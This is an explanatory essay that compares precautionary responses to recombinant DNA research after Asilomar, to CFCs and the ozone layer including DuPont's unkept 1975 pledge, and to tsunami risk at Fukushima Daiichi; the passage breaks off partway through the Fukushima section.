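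*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The safeguards were to be strictest at the beginning, when people knew least. Physical containment would keep bacteria inside the laboratory, and biological containment would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The table gives the four levels of physical containment, with NIH's later labels, P1 to P4.

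| Level | Main laboratory precautions | Example from the Asilomar recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal (P1) | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low (P2) | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into the safest available bacteria |
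| Moderate (P3) | Gloves, inward airflow, safety cabinets for transfers | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into weakened bacteria |
| High (P4) | Air locks, showers, treatment of all air and waste | Adding antibiotic resistance to a highly virulent human pathogen |

A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

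These recommendations were voluntary until June 1976, when NIH issued its own guidelines and said it would stop funding researchers who broke them. NIH had spent sixteen months on the rules. Most critics of its July 1975 draft thought it too lax, and the final version was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. NIH published it without waiting for the usual environmental review because officials judged that a delay would make hazardous organisms more likely to escape. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), other federal agencies agreed to apply the same rules to researchers they funded.

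NIH graded the bacteria as well as the laboratories. EK1 was K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of E. coli. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. An EK3 strain was an EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests.

In 1974, Berg's abandoned experiment, joining SV40 DNA to a plasmid, counted as Type 2 work, so researchers deferred it. After Asilomar, they could do it in a moderate-risk laboratory if they used bacteria with little ability to grow outside it. They could put a purified piece of SV40 that did not cause cancer into ordinary laboratory bacteria, but still at the moderate level. (NIH's 1976 statement lists the Asilomar requirement for such a piece as minimal, which does not match the conference's published text.) Under the 1976 guidelines, Berg's experiment would have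 needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

NIH illustrated the need for several barriers with a hypothetical low-risk experiment. It gave each bacterium a one in 100 chance of escaping, a one in 10,000 chance of then surviving, and a one in a million chance of then establishing itself somewhere it could multiply. The combined chance is one in a trillion, but one litre of culture with a billion bacteria per millilitre contains a trillion bacteria, so on average one would establish itself. Using bacteria a million times less likely to survive would cut the chance of that happening to one in a million.

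NIH had no data on the later steps, such as whether enough bacteria would reach other living things and make enough of a harmful protein. In this example, it therefore assumed that every later step was certain to happen. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty most by studying what happened to K-12 in a living gut and whether cloned virus genes could still cause infection.

### How researchers settled the question

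After decades in laboratories, K-12 had become poorly suited to the gut. In 1975 the British bacteriologists H. Williams Smith and E. S. Anderson separately published tests in which people swallowed it. The bacteria disappeared from the gut within days. This was reassuring about K-12 itself, but even a short stay might give it time to pass a plasmid to bacteria better adapted to the gut.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, set out to weaken K-12 further. His strain, χ1776, needed nutrients that are scarce in the gut, and bile salts killed it. NIH certified it as an EK2 host in December 1976. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed, so they were not enough on their own to show that the work was safe. Curtiss had been one of the more cautious scientists in 1974, but in April 1977 he wrote to NIH's director that he now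 thought recombinant work with K-12 posed no danger to the public.

In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported that they agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must colonise the gut, resist the body's defences, do damage and spread to other people. One added gene would not give K-12 all those abilities. Some participants complained that Gorbach's summary understated the risk, because they had not agreed that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to wild strains.

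The Falmouth participants had expertise that most people at Asilomar lacked. Berg and colleagues acknowledged in 1975 that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that they would need help from people who did. A similar meeting in 1974 could not have used all the later tests, but it might have shown much sooner how hard it was to make K-12 dangerous.

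Four NIH scientists, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then tested the fear about tumour viruses. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in newborn rodents. It infects mice at very low doses, so they could detect even a little remaining activity. To find out how dangerous this kind of Type 2 experiment was, they had to do one, and they did it in a P4 laboratory three years after Asilomar.

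The team put the complete polyoma genome into plasmids and the plasmids into weakened E. coli. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection. For comparison, they also tested the virus itself and its free DNA. They reported in 1979 that the mice given the bacteria did not become infected. The purified plasmids were not infectious either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA out of them.

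The team found an exception when they put two copies of the polyoma genome end to end in a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting the product could infect mice, because the double copy allows a mouse cell to recover one complete viral genome. Even so, the product was far less infectious than polyoma itself, and the team concluded that cloning had reduced the virus's activity by many orders of magnitude. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that this reading was too favourable, since the experiments had also revealed a new way for viral DNA to cause infection.

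The polyoma tests made an accidental cancer epidemic from K-12 look very unlikely, but they could not prove that all recombinant DNA was safe, because they covered one virus and mostly one species of bacterium. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the laboratory combinations were less novel than they had seemed in 1974.

NIH relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. A revision announced in December 1978 lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments. In January 1980, NIH moved most experiments with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level of containment. This was the most important change because about 80% of studies used K-12, according to the Congressional Research Service. Further revisions followed in the early 1980s. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, still described the risks as hypothetical in his history of the guidelines. By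 2015, the rules placed few constraints on recombinant research.

### What the precaution cost

The moratorium delayed two types of experiment by about seven months. The guidelines delayed research more, because some researchers had to wait for suitable laboratories and others for NIH to certify the weakened bacteria they needed.

NIH estimated in 1976 that a moderate-risk laboratory needed one safety cabinet, at about $5,000, for every three workers. If the building lacked suitable ventilation, installing it would cost about $200 per square foot. At those prices, a 600-square-foot laboratory for six people would have cost about $130,000, nearly all of it for ventilation. A small high-risk facility with two rooms, each 10 feet by 20, would have cost about $750,000. Fewer than 30 existing facilities in the country could potentially have qualified.

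The rules also affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. People with diabetes then used insulin from pigs and cattle, and several groups hoped to replace it. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the episode led to questions in the Senate. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard went to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, to try to clone the human gene. Contamination ruined the experiment, and the group cloned rat insulin again.

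Meanwhile, Genentech and its academic partners built the human insulin genes chemically. Synthetic genes contained no unknown stretches of human DNA, so they did not require the same containment. Genentech announced its success in September 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. The rules clearly hindered Gilbert's group, but it is uncertain whether they delayed insulin for patients, because Genentech's method largely avoided them.

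In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's plan for a moderate-risk laboratory led to a public fight. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend moderate- and high-risk work for three months, and it later extended the request. A review board made up mostly of non-scientists heard evidence from both sides. In early 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Scientists there waited about seven months, roughly as long as the original moratorium.

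### Success, overreaction or too narrow

Supporters of Asilomar regard it as a success of self-restraint. Competing scientists deferred work they wanted to do, the rules loosened as evidence accumulated, and no known epidemic resulted from the research. Berg thought the open process won scientists a great deal of public trust. The new rules also improved safety in laboratories where many people had little training in handling microbes.

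This record shows that scientists could agree to a short halt, but not that their precautions would have stopped a real danger. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month. New procedures that halved the chance of an outbreak would halve the harm if the organism caused a mild stomach illness, but if its first outbreak could destroy civilisation, they would delay that outbreak by about a month.

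Watson came to think that he and his colleagues had overreacted to a danger they had no evidence for. Some scientists had doubted the danger from early on. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that bacteria carrying foreign genes would usually compete badly with natural ones. NIH similarly calculated in 1976 that if altered bacteria began as 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their rivals, they would fall to one in a million after about 207 generations, or a little over a week for bacteria that divide every hour.

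Watson's criticism seems weak when applied to the 1974 halt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay cost $10 million and a spreading infection would have cost $100 billion. The halt was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an infection by more than one in 10,000. Nobody in 1974 had the data to show that the chance was smaller than that. Some altered bacteria might also have gained an advantage, such as antibiotic resistance, and Davis's general argument would not rule this out.

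His criticism is stronger against the 1976 guidelines. They were expensive and lasted for years, and some of the bacteriological knowledge that undermined them was already available when NIH wrote them. But NIH loosened them within three years. It had argued in 1976 that a law would be harder to revise, and that seems right, since Congress would have had to act each time.

Other critics thought the scientists had asked too narrow a question. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and they consulted few experts on public health or the environment. Most participants stood to benefit if the research continued. Baltimore and Berg replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They doubted that the same format would work for disputes about values, such as the one over stem-cell research.

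The omission of weapons was serious. One of the conference's working groups did warn about military uses and recommend an international ban. In July 1975 the American arms control agency confirmed that the existing Biological Weapons Convention already covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, but it was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and safer laboratories and weakened bacteria could not stop it.

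### Mirror bacteria and the return to Asilomar

In February 2025, about 300 people, including ethicists, social scientists and security specialists, met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They discussed biological weapons and AI, among other subjects. Small groups wrote "entreaties", short appeals that participants could choose to sign, and one of these opposed the creation of mirror life. The participants did not try to agree on one set of rules.

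Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

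In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned about the risks of mirror bacteria (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. As of November 2026, nobody had made one. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND, that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

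The timing for mirror bacteria is very different from 1974, when researchers already had the plasmids and were planning the experiments. Grace found no sign that the Asilomar participants were preparing for dangers fifteen years away. Stopping early should disrupt less research in the case of mirror bacteria, since no laboratory has to give up an organism it already uses. But the halt would have to last much longer, and there is no safe equivalent of the polyoma test. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but they would have to build a complete mirror bacterium before they could test one.

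Mirror molecules are also useful in their own right and may lead to new medicines, so it is difficult to decide which steps towards a living mirror cell should be off limits. In June, Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. A month later, Ireland (2026) found in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that experts broadly opposed creating mirror life but that preventing it was proving harder than one might expect.

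## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1992

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed the first commercial one in 1928 to replace the poisonous and flammable gases in home refrigerators. By the 1970s manufacturers also used CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam, cool cars and clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light.

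Berg's committee asked biologists to defer some gene-splicing experiments that same summer. The biologists could study the danger while nobody did the risky work, but the CFC industry was already established, and its gases kept escaping while scientists argued. American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Governments then did little more until 1987, when they agreed to halve production. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, promised in 1975 to stop if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and announced a phase-out in 1988.

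### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where sunlight constantly makes it from ordinary oxygen and natural reactions destroy it.

CFCs hardly react with anything. That makes them safe in a kitchen, but it also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

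Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen and freeing the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. Because the reaction does not use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it drifts down and rain washes it out.

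Most of the chlorine is usually bound up in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone, and dozens of other reactions determine how long it stays there. The two steps above were fairly well established from early on, but the size of the eventual ozone loss depended on the other reactions, many of which chemists had measured poorly.

### A gas that lasts a century

CFC-12, the main refrigerant, stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average. With exponential decay, half of a release remains after about 69 years and 37% after a century. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), scientists understood in the 1970s that ozone loss would therefore continue long after emissions fell.

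Such a gas also builds up even when emissions stay level, because factories add it faster than the atmosphere removes it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, recounts that in 1986 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. For a gas with a 100-year lifetime, this implies that the air already held about 15 years' worth of emissions, since it would then lose 0.15 years' worth annually. If emissions change to a fraction E of their old level, the amount in the air after t years is

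S(t) = 100E + (15 − 100E)e^(−t/100).

The table applies the formula to four policies. It is only a rough guide, because CFCs differ in lifetime and old refrigerators keep leaking them after production stops.

| Policy | In the air after 30 years | In the air after 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze emissions | 37 | 69 |
| Cut them by 50% | 24 | 37 |
| Cut them by 85% | 15 | 15 |
| Stop completely | 11 | 5.5 |

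*Amounts are in years of emissions at the old rate, starting from 15.*

If governments freeze emissions for ten years while scientists study the problem, and then stop them completely, the amount in the air rises from 15 to about 23 during the study. It then takes another 43 years to fall back to 15. If governments had stopped emissions at the outset, the amount would have fallen to about 9 by then.

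If Molina and Rowland were right, every year spent studying CFCs before acting was certain to add to the damage, whereas a tsunami may or may not strike while engineers study the risk. By the time anyone could see the harm from CFCs, decades of further ozone loss would already be unavoidable.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

More than half of all CFCs went into low-value products, mainly sprays such as deodorants and insecticides. Molina and Rowland called for a ban on these first. At a press conference, the two chemists warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The industry responded with full-page newspaper advertisements, and one trade magazine suggested that the pair were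 Soviet agents. DuPont argued that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs and asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science.

In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions on CFCs if a study by the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. This was close to a *trigger*, an observation named in advance that is supposed to set off a precaution, and the task force left the judgement to an outside body. In 1976 the Academy estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range of 2% to 20%. In March 1978 three American agencies banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, with exceptions for some uses, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

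Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs. Researchers had found the gases in the stratosphere, but the argument that they were harmful was based on laboratory chemistry and computer models.

Consumers had already led many companies to abandon CFC propellants before regulators banned them. The household-products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other large firms followed. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the ban, and that the alternatives were much cheaper.

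The ban was sound even for someone who doubted the theory. If a 10% ozone loss meant 80,000 cases a year, a 7% loss would mean roughly 56,000. A sceptic who gave the theory a one in ten chance of being right should still have expected 5,600 extra cases a year in the long run, and avoiding some of them required only a different propellant.

The American ban on CFC sprays was also a staged precaution, since it did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents. Canada and Sweden introduced bans too, but most of Europe went on using CFC sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted without Europe. DuPont remembered this loss when the next round of regulation approached.

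### The stall of the early 1980s

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little interest in more regulation. The Academy's estimates of eventual ozone loss then fell sharply.

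| Academy report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | About 7% | First full estimate |
| 1979 | About 16% | A key reaction proved much faster than chemists had thought |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% | New measurements of other reaction rates |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | Further revisions to the chemistry |

(Maxwell and Briscoe attach the 2% to 4% figure to both of the later reports, but the 1982 report gave the higher range.)

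There were two good reasons to be cautious about the falling estimates of ozone loss, although a regulator who saw only the latest one might reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking. First, the estimates had more than doubled and then fallen by about four-fifths within eight years, which suggested that modellers did not yet understand the chemistry well enough for anyone to rely on the newest number. Second, the estimates were based on constant emissions. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in American sprays, and the industry expected that growth to continue at several per cent a year.

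All the models also included reactions between gases but left out those on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turned out to matter enormously over Antarctica. An expert consensus on 2% to 4% would therefore have been wrong there, no matter how carefully scientists had measured each reaction rate.

Postponing a full ban was defensible given the falling estimates, but letting work on substitutes lapse was much harder to defend. Chemists needed years to develop a new refrigerant and test it for toxicity, so an early start would have shortened any later phase-out at modest expense. DuPont said that customers would never pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap. That was probably true, but a small tax on CFCs could have changed it. Congress introduced such a tax in 1989.

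### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but not to cut CFCs. According to UNEP, nobody could yet distinguish a loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, but models predicted substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and recovery would take decades to centuries.

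Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had been falling sharply every southern spring. By 1984 the October level was around 40% below its earlier average. No model had predicted anything like it. According to Andersen and colleagues, instruments at several stations had recorded low readings from 1981, and Japanese scientists had published theirs in 1984 without recognising their importance. The scientists most involved in ozone policy were not watching Antarctica closely, because they did not expect anything to happen there.

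Farman blamed CFCs at once, although he had not shown that they were the cause. Other scientists proposed natural explanations, such as a change in the winds that bring ozone to the pole. The correct explanation involves thin clouds that form in the stratosphere in winter, when a ring of strong wind around Antarctica traps very cold air. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the cloud particles and release their chlorine in a form that spring sunlight quickly breaks into atoms. Chlorine that had been harmless for months then suddenly starts to destroy ozone.

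About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. American research aircraft were still flying into it to find out. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it to half of the 1986 level by 1998. The idea of a "hole" had frightened the public in a way that a slow downward trend on a graph had not, and Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the hole was a political trigger for the agreement even if it was not a scientific one.

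Even without the ozone hole, the negotiators had a scientific case, since models still predicted serious losses if emissions grew. But the 50% cut they agreed on was a compromise, and by the rough formula above it would still have let CFC-12 rise by about 60% in thirty years. The treaty was effective partly because it provided for revision, with expert panels required from 1990 to reassess the science and technology at least every four years. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

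The evidence grew stronger within weeks of the signing. The aircraft had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide in the same air that was losing ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen outside Antarctica too, by 1.7% to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere and by up to 6% there in winter.

*The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out that September, citing the panel's findings. In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem but whose use of CFCs was growing fast. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

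### DuPont's pledge and reversal

In 1972, before there was a theory that chlorofluorocarbons harmed the ozone layer, DuPont invited other producers to discuss where the gases were going, since the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. The producers went on to fund at least $20 million of research, according to Andersen and colleagues.

In June 1975, with Congress considering a ban on CFC sprays, DuPont ran an advertisement in the *New York Times*. The advertisement, quoted in a paper highly critical of the company (Greenpeace, 1997), said that if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these gases caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, DuPont was prepared to stop making them. Two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman dismissing the ozone theory as science fiction.

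By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Around 1980 the company stopped funding this research. Greenpeace attributes the decision to Reagan's election, which removed the threat of regulation. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, said expensive substitutes could not compete. The two accounts are compatible, because only regulation could have made customers buy the substitutes.

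DuPont changed its position in 1986. Two of its scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, combined the kinds of models used in an international assessment the year before with industry data on rising production. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice not to let production rise above its existing level, and in September the company publicly supported international limits. But by the formula above, the amount of CFC-12 in the air would still have more than doubled in thirty years under a freeze.

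DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol but resisted going further. In early 1988 three senators asked Heckert to honour the company's 1975 pledge. He replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by its promise, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. McFarland, the panel's only industry member, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont all but end CFC production. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and the company announced its phase-out on 24 March.

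DuPont kept making CFCs that spring. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported at the time that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. DuPont was relying on 134a, a chlorine-free compound that still had to pass years of safety tests. Another promising substitute, intended for cleaning electronics, had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

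### Why the pledge had so little effect

In its 1975 advertisement, DuPont did not define "reputable evidence" or specify how much ozone loss would count as a hazard, and it named no one outside the company to decide. For thirteen years, DuPont itself judged whether it had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons, even though it would lose money by stopping.

If DuPont had instead promised to begin a phase-out once the Academy estimated an eventual ozone loss of at least 5%, the condition would have been met at the first opportunity, in 1976. A 10% threshold would have been met only in 1979, and the estimate would have fallen below it again in 1982. A precise trigger would therefore have needed a rule for what to do if the evidence reversed. For example, the rule might have required DuPont to keep developing substitutes even if the estimate fell, but to cut production only if it stayed high.

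In practice DuPont waited for something close to proof of harm. In 1979 it stressed that nobody had detected ozone depletion, and in March 1988 Heckert wrote that there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change. For a gas that lasts a century, this standard almost guarantees acting too late, because observers can detect a loss only once it has begun, and the gas already in the air will prolong it for decades. A useful trigger for action would therefore have had to be based on a forecast.

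DuPont had also made no preparations to keep its promise. A manufacturer that needs at least five years to replace a product has to start developing the replacement well before the evidence is conclusive, but DuPont had cut back the work that would have let it stop quickly.

Still, the pledge had some use. The senators could hold DuPont to it in 1988, and after the panel reported, the company would have found it very embarrassing to break it. But for most of the thirteen years, the pledge probably helped DuPont more than the ozone layer, because it made requests for delay sound responsible.

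### Evidence, regulation or profit

Heckert said that DuPont reversed its position as soon as hard evidence appeared. Another DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

The dates in March 1988 support this account. In the twenty days between the letter and the announcement, neither the market for CFCs nor the law changed, but the panel published its measurements. The account fits the preceding months less well. The aircraft results had tied chlorine to the Antarctic hole the previous autumn, and DuPont had not treated them as sufficient. Perhaps its managers thought that a hole over an almost uninhabited continent was not the health hazard they had promised to act on. As Maxwell and Briscoe point out, the panel's report also made stricter regulation much more likely, so the timing does not clearly show whether DuPont was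 responding to science or to politics.

Fear of American regulation better explains DuPont's change of position in 1986. Under a court settlement with environmental campaigners, the EPA had to decide by late 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further. Steed and the director of the industry Alliance believed that strict domestic rules would certainly follow unless the industry acted. DuPont had already lost business to European producers after the aerosol ban, and a treaty would bind its competitors too. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was no crisis, and it objected specifically to "unilateral regulation".

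Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. After the aerosol ban, American factories could make more CFCs than they could sell, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies could make them. If a substitute sold at five times the price but replaced only 40% of the old volume, revenue would double. Customers had no reason to pay such prices while CFCs were legal, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. The head of DuPont's CFC business spoke openly of its "tremendous market potential".

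Several facts count against profit as the main cause. The main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, yet DuPont responded at that time by cutting research on substitutes and fighting regulation. A company that saw a ban as an opportunity would probably have done the reverse. Developing substitutes was also risky, since one might fail its safety tests or a competitor might develop one first. And the profits proved less secure than DuPont hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, Congress taxed CFCs, and regulators soon restricted some of the substitutes too. By 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to the new fluorine-based gases.

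This last objection is weaker than it looks, because DuPont could not foresee those disappointments in 1986. The timing is a more serious problem. A steady interest in selling something more profitable cannot by itself explain why the company changed course when it did. (Expiring patents, a popular explanation, do even worse. The original CFC patents dated from around 1930 and had run out decades earlier.)

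Most plausibly, the threat of regulation moved DuPont to support limits in 1986, and the prospect of selling substitutes made this much easier to accept. At that point the company still wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. The panel's findings in 1988 led it to move faster. Maxwell and Briscoe think the decision was effectively made two years earlier, but if so, it is hard to see why Heckert argued against dramatic cuts on 4 March.

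The switch also cost users less than the industry had feared. In 1987 an expert team assembled by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If CFCs sold for $1.50 a kilogram and a substitute sold for five times as much, the substitute would add $6 to the cost of a refrigerator containing one kilogram. Redesigning compressors and retesting equipment cost more than the gas, but manufacturers could spread that expense over several years.

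### What the treaty prevented

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3% a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. By then the midday summer sun in cities such as Washington would have burned fair skin in about five minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of signing the treaty in 1987, because governments would surely have acted as the losses mounted. It is more useful for judging how bad the danger was. The 2% to 4% estimates that had reassured people in the early 1980s would have been far too low if CFC use had kept growing.

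Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The ozone hole still forms every year. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reported that unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

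The United Nations' 2022 assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Antarctic ozone would recover about 70 years after industrial countries stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons.

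The ozone layer may recover later than those dates. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this was far too low. The true figure is about 3.6%, according to Down To Earth's summary of their results in *Repair delayed* (2026), and use of these chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by six to eleven years.

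## Tsunami protection at Fukushima Daiichi before 2011

The harm from CFCs built up over decades, so governments could still limit it after scientists had measured the first ozone losses. A tsunami does its damage within hours, and nobody can predict the year it will come. TEPCO had known since 2008 of an estimate that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the Pacific coast north of Tokyo. The company was still studying the risk on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site.

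### The site and the water

In the 1960s TEPCO cut a bluff about 30 metres high down to 10 metres to make room for the plant's six reactors. The lower site made it easier to bring in heavy equipment and pump up seawater, and put the buildings closer to bedrock. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, argue that the company gave too little thought to Japan's history of tsunamis in lowering the site. TEPCO designed the plant for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached nearby in 1960.

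| Level | Metres above the plant's reference sea level |
| --- | --- |
| Original design wave | 3.1 |
| Ground at the seawater pumps | 4 |
| Design wave after TEPCO's 2002 review | 5.7 |
| Design wave after its 2009 review | 6.1 |
| Ground at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Ground at reactors 5 and 6 | 13 |
| Wave of 11 March 2011, just before landfall | about 13 |
| Flood around the main buildings | 14 to 15 in many places, over 17 in a few |

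The three reactors that were running in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. But the radioactive material in a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and pumps must carry it away. The earthquake cut every power line to the plant, so emergency diesel generators took over. About 45 minutes later the tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps and flooded the basements, which held many of the generators and most of the switchgear and batteries. Without cooling, the water in the reactors boiled away and the exposed fuel melted. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this damage began in reactor 1 three or four hours after the earthquake.

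Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a level beyond which a small extra load causes a sudden, disastrous failure. Okuyama describes two at Fukushima Daiichi. A wave much above 6 metres would disable the seawater pumps, and one above 10 metres would enter the buildings and cut off the power. Some of TEPCO's engineers assumed that a wave beyond the second level would almost certainly damage the reactor cores.

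### The earthquake evaluation of 2002

The floor of the Pacific slides under north-eastern Japan at the Japan Trench. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term evaluation of the earthquakes to expect there. The headquarters counted three large *tsunami earthquakes*, which raise much bigger waves than their shaking would suggest, near the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. There was no record of one off Fukushima, but the headquarters treated the whole strip along the trench as a single zone in which one of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere.

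Three earthquakes in 400 years is one every 133 years on average. If they strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t/133),

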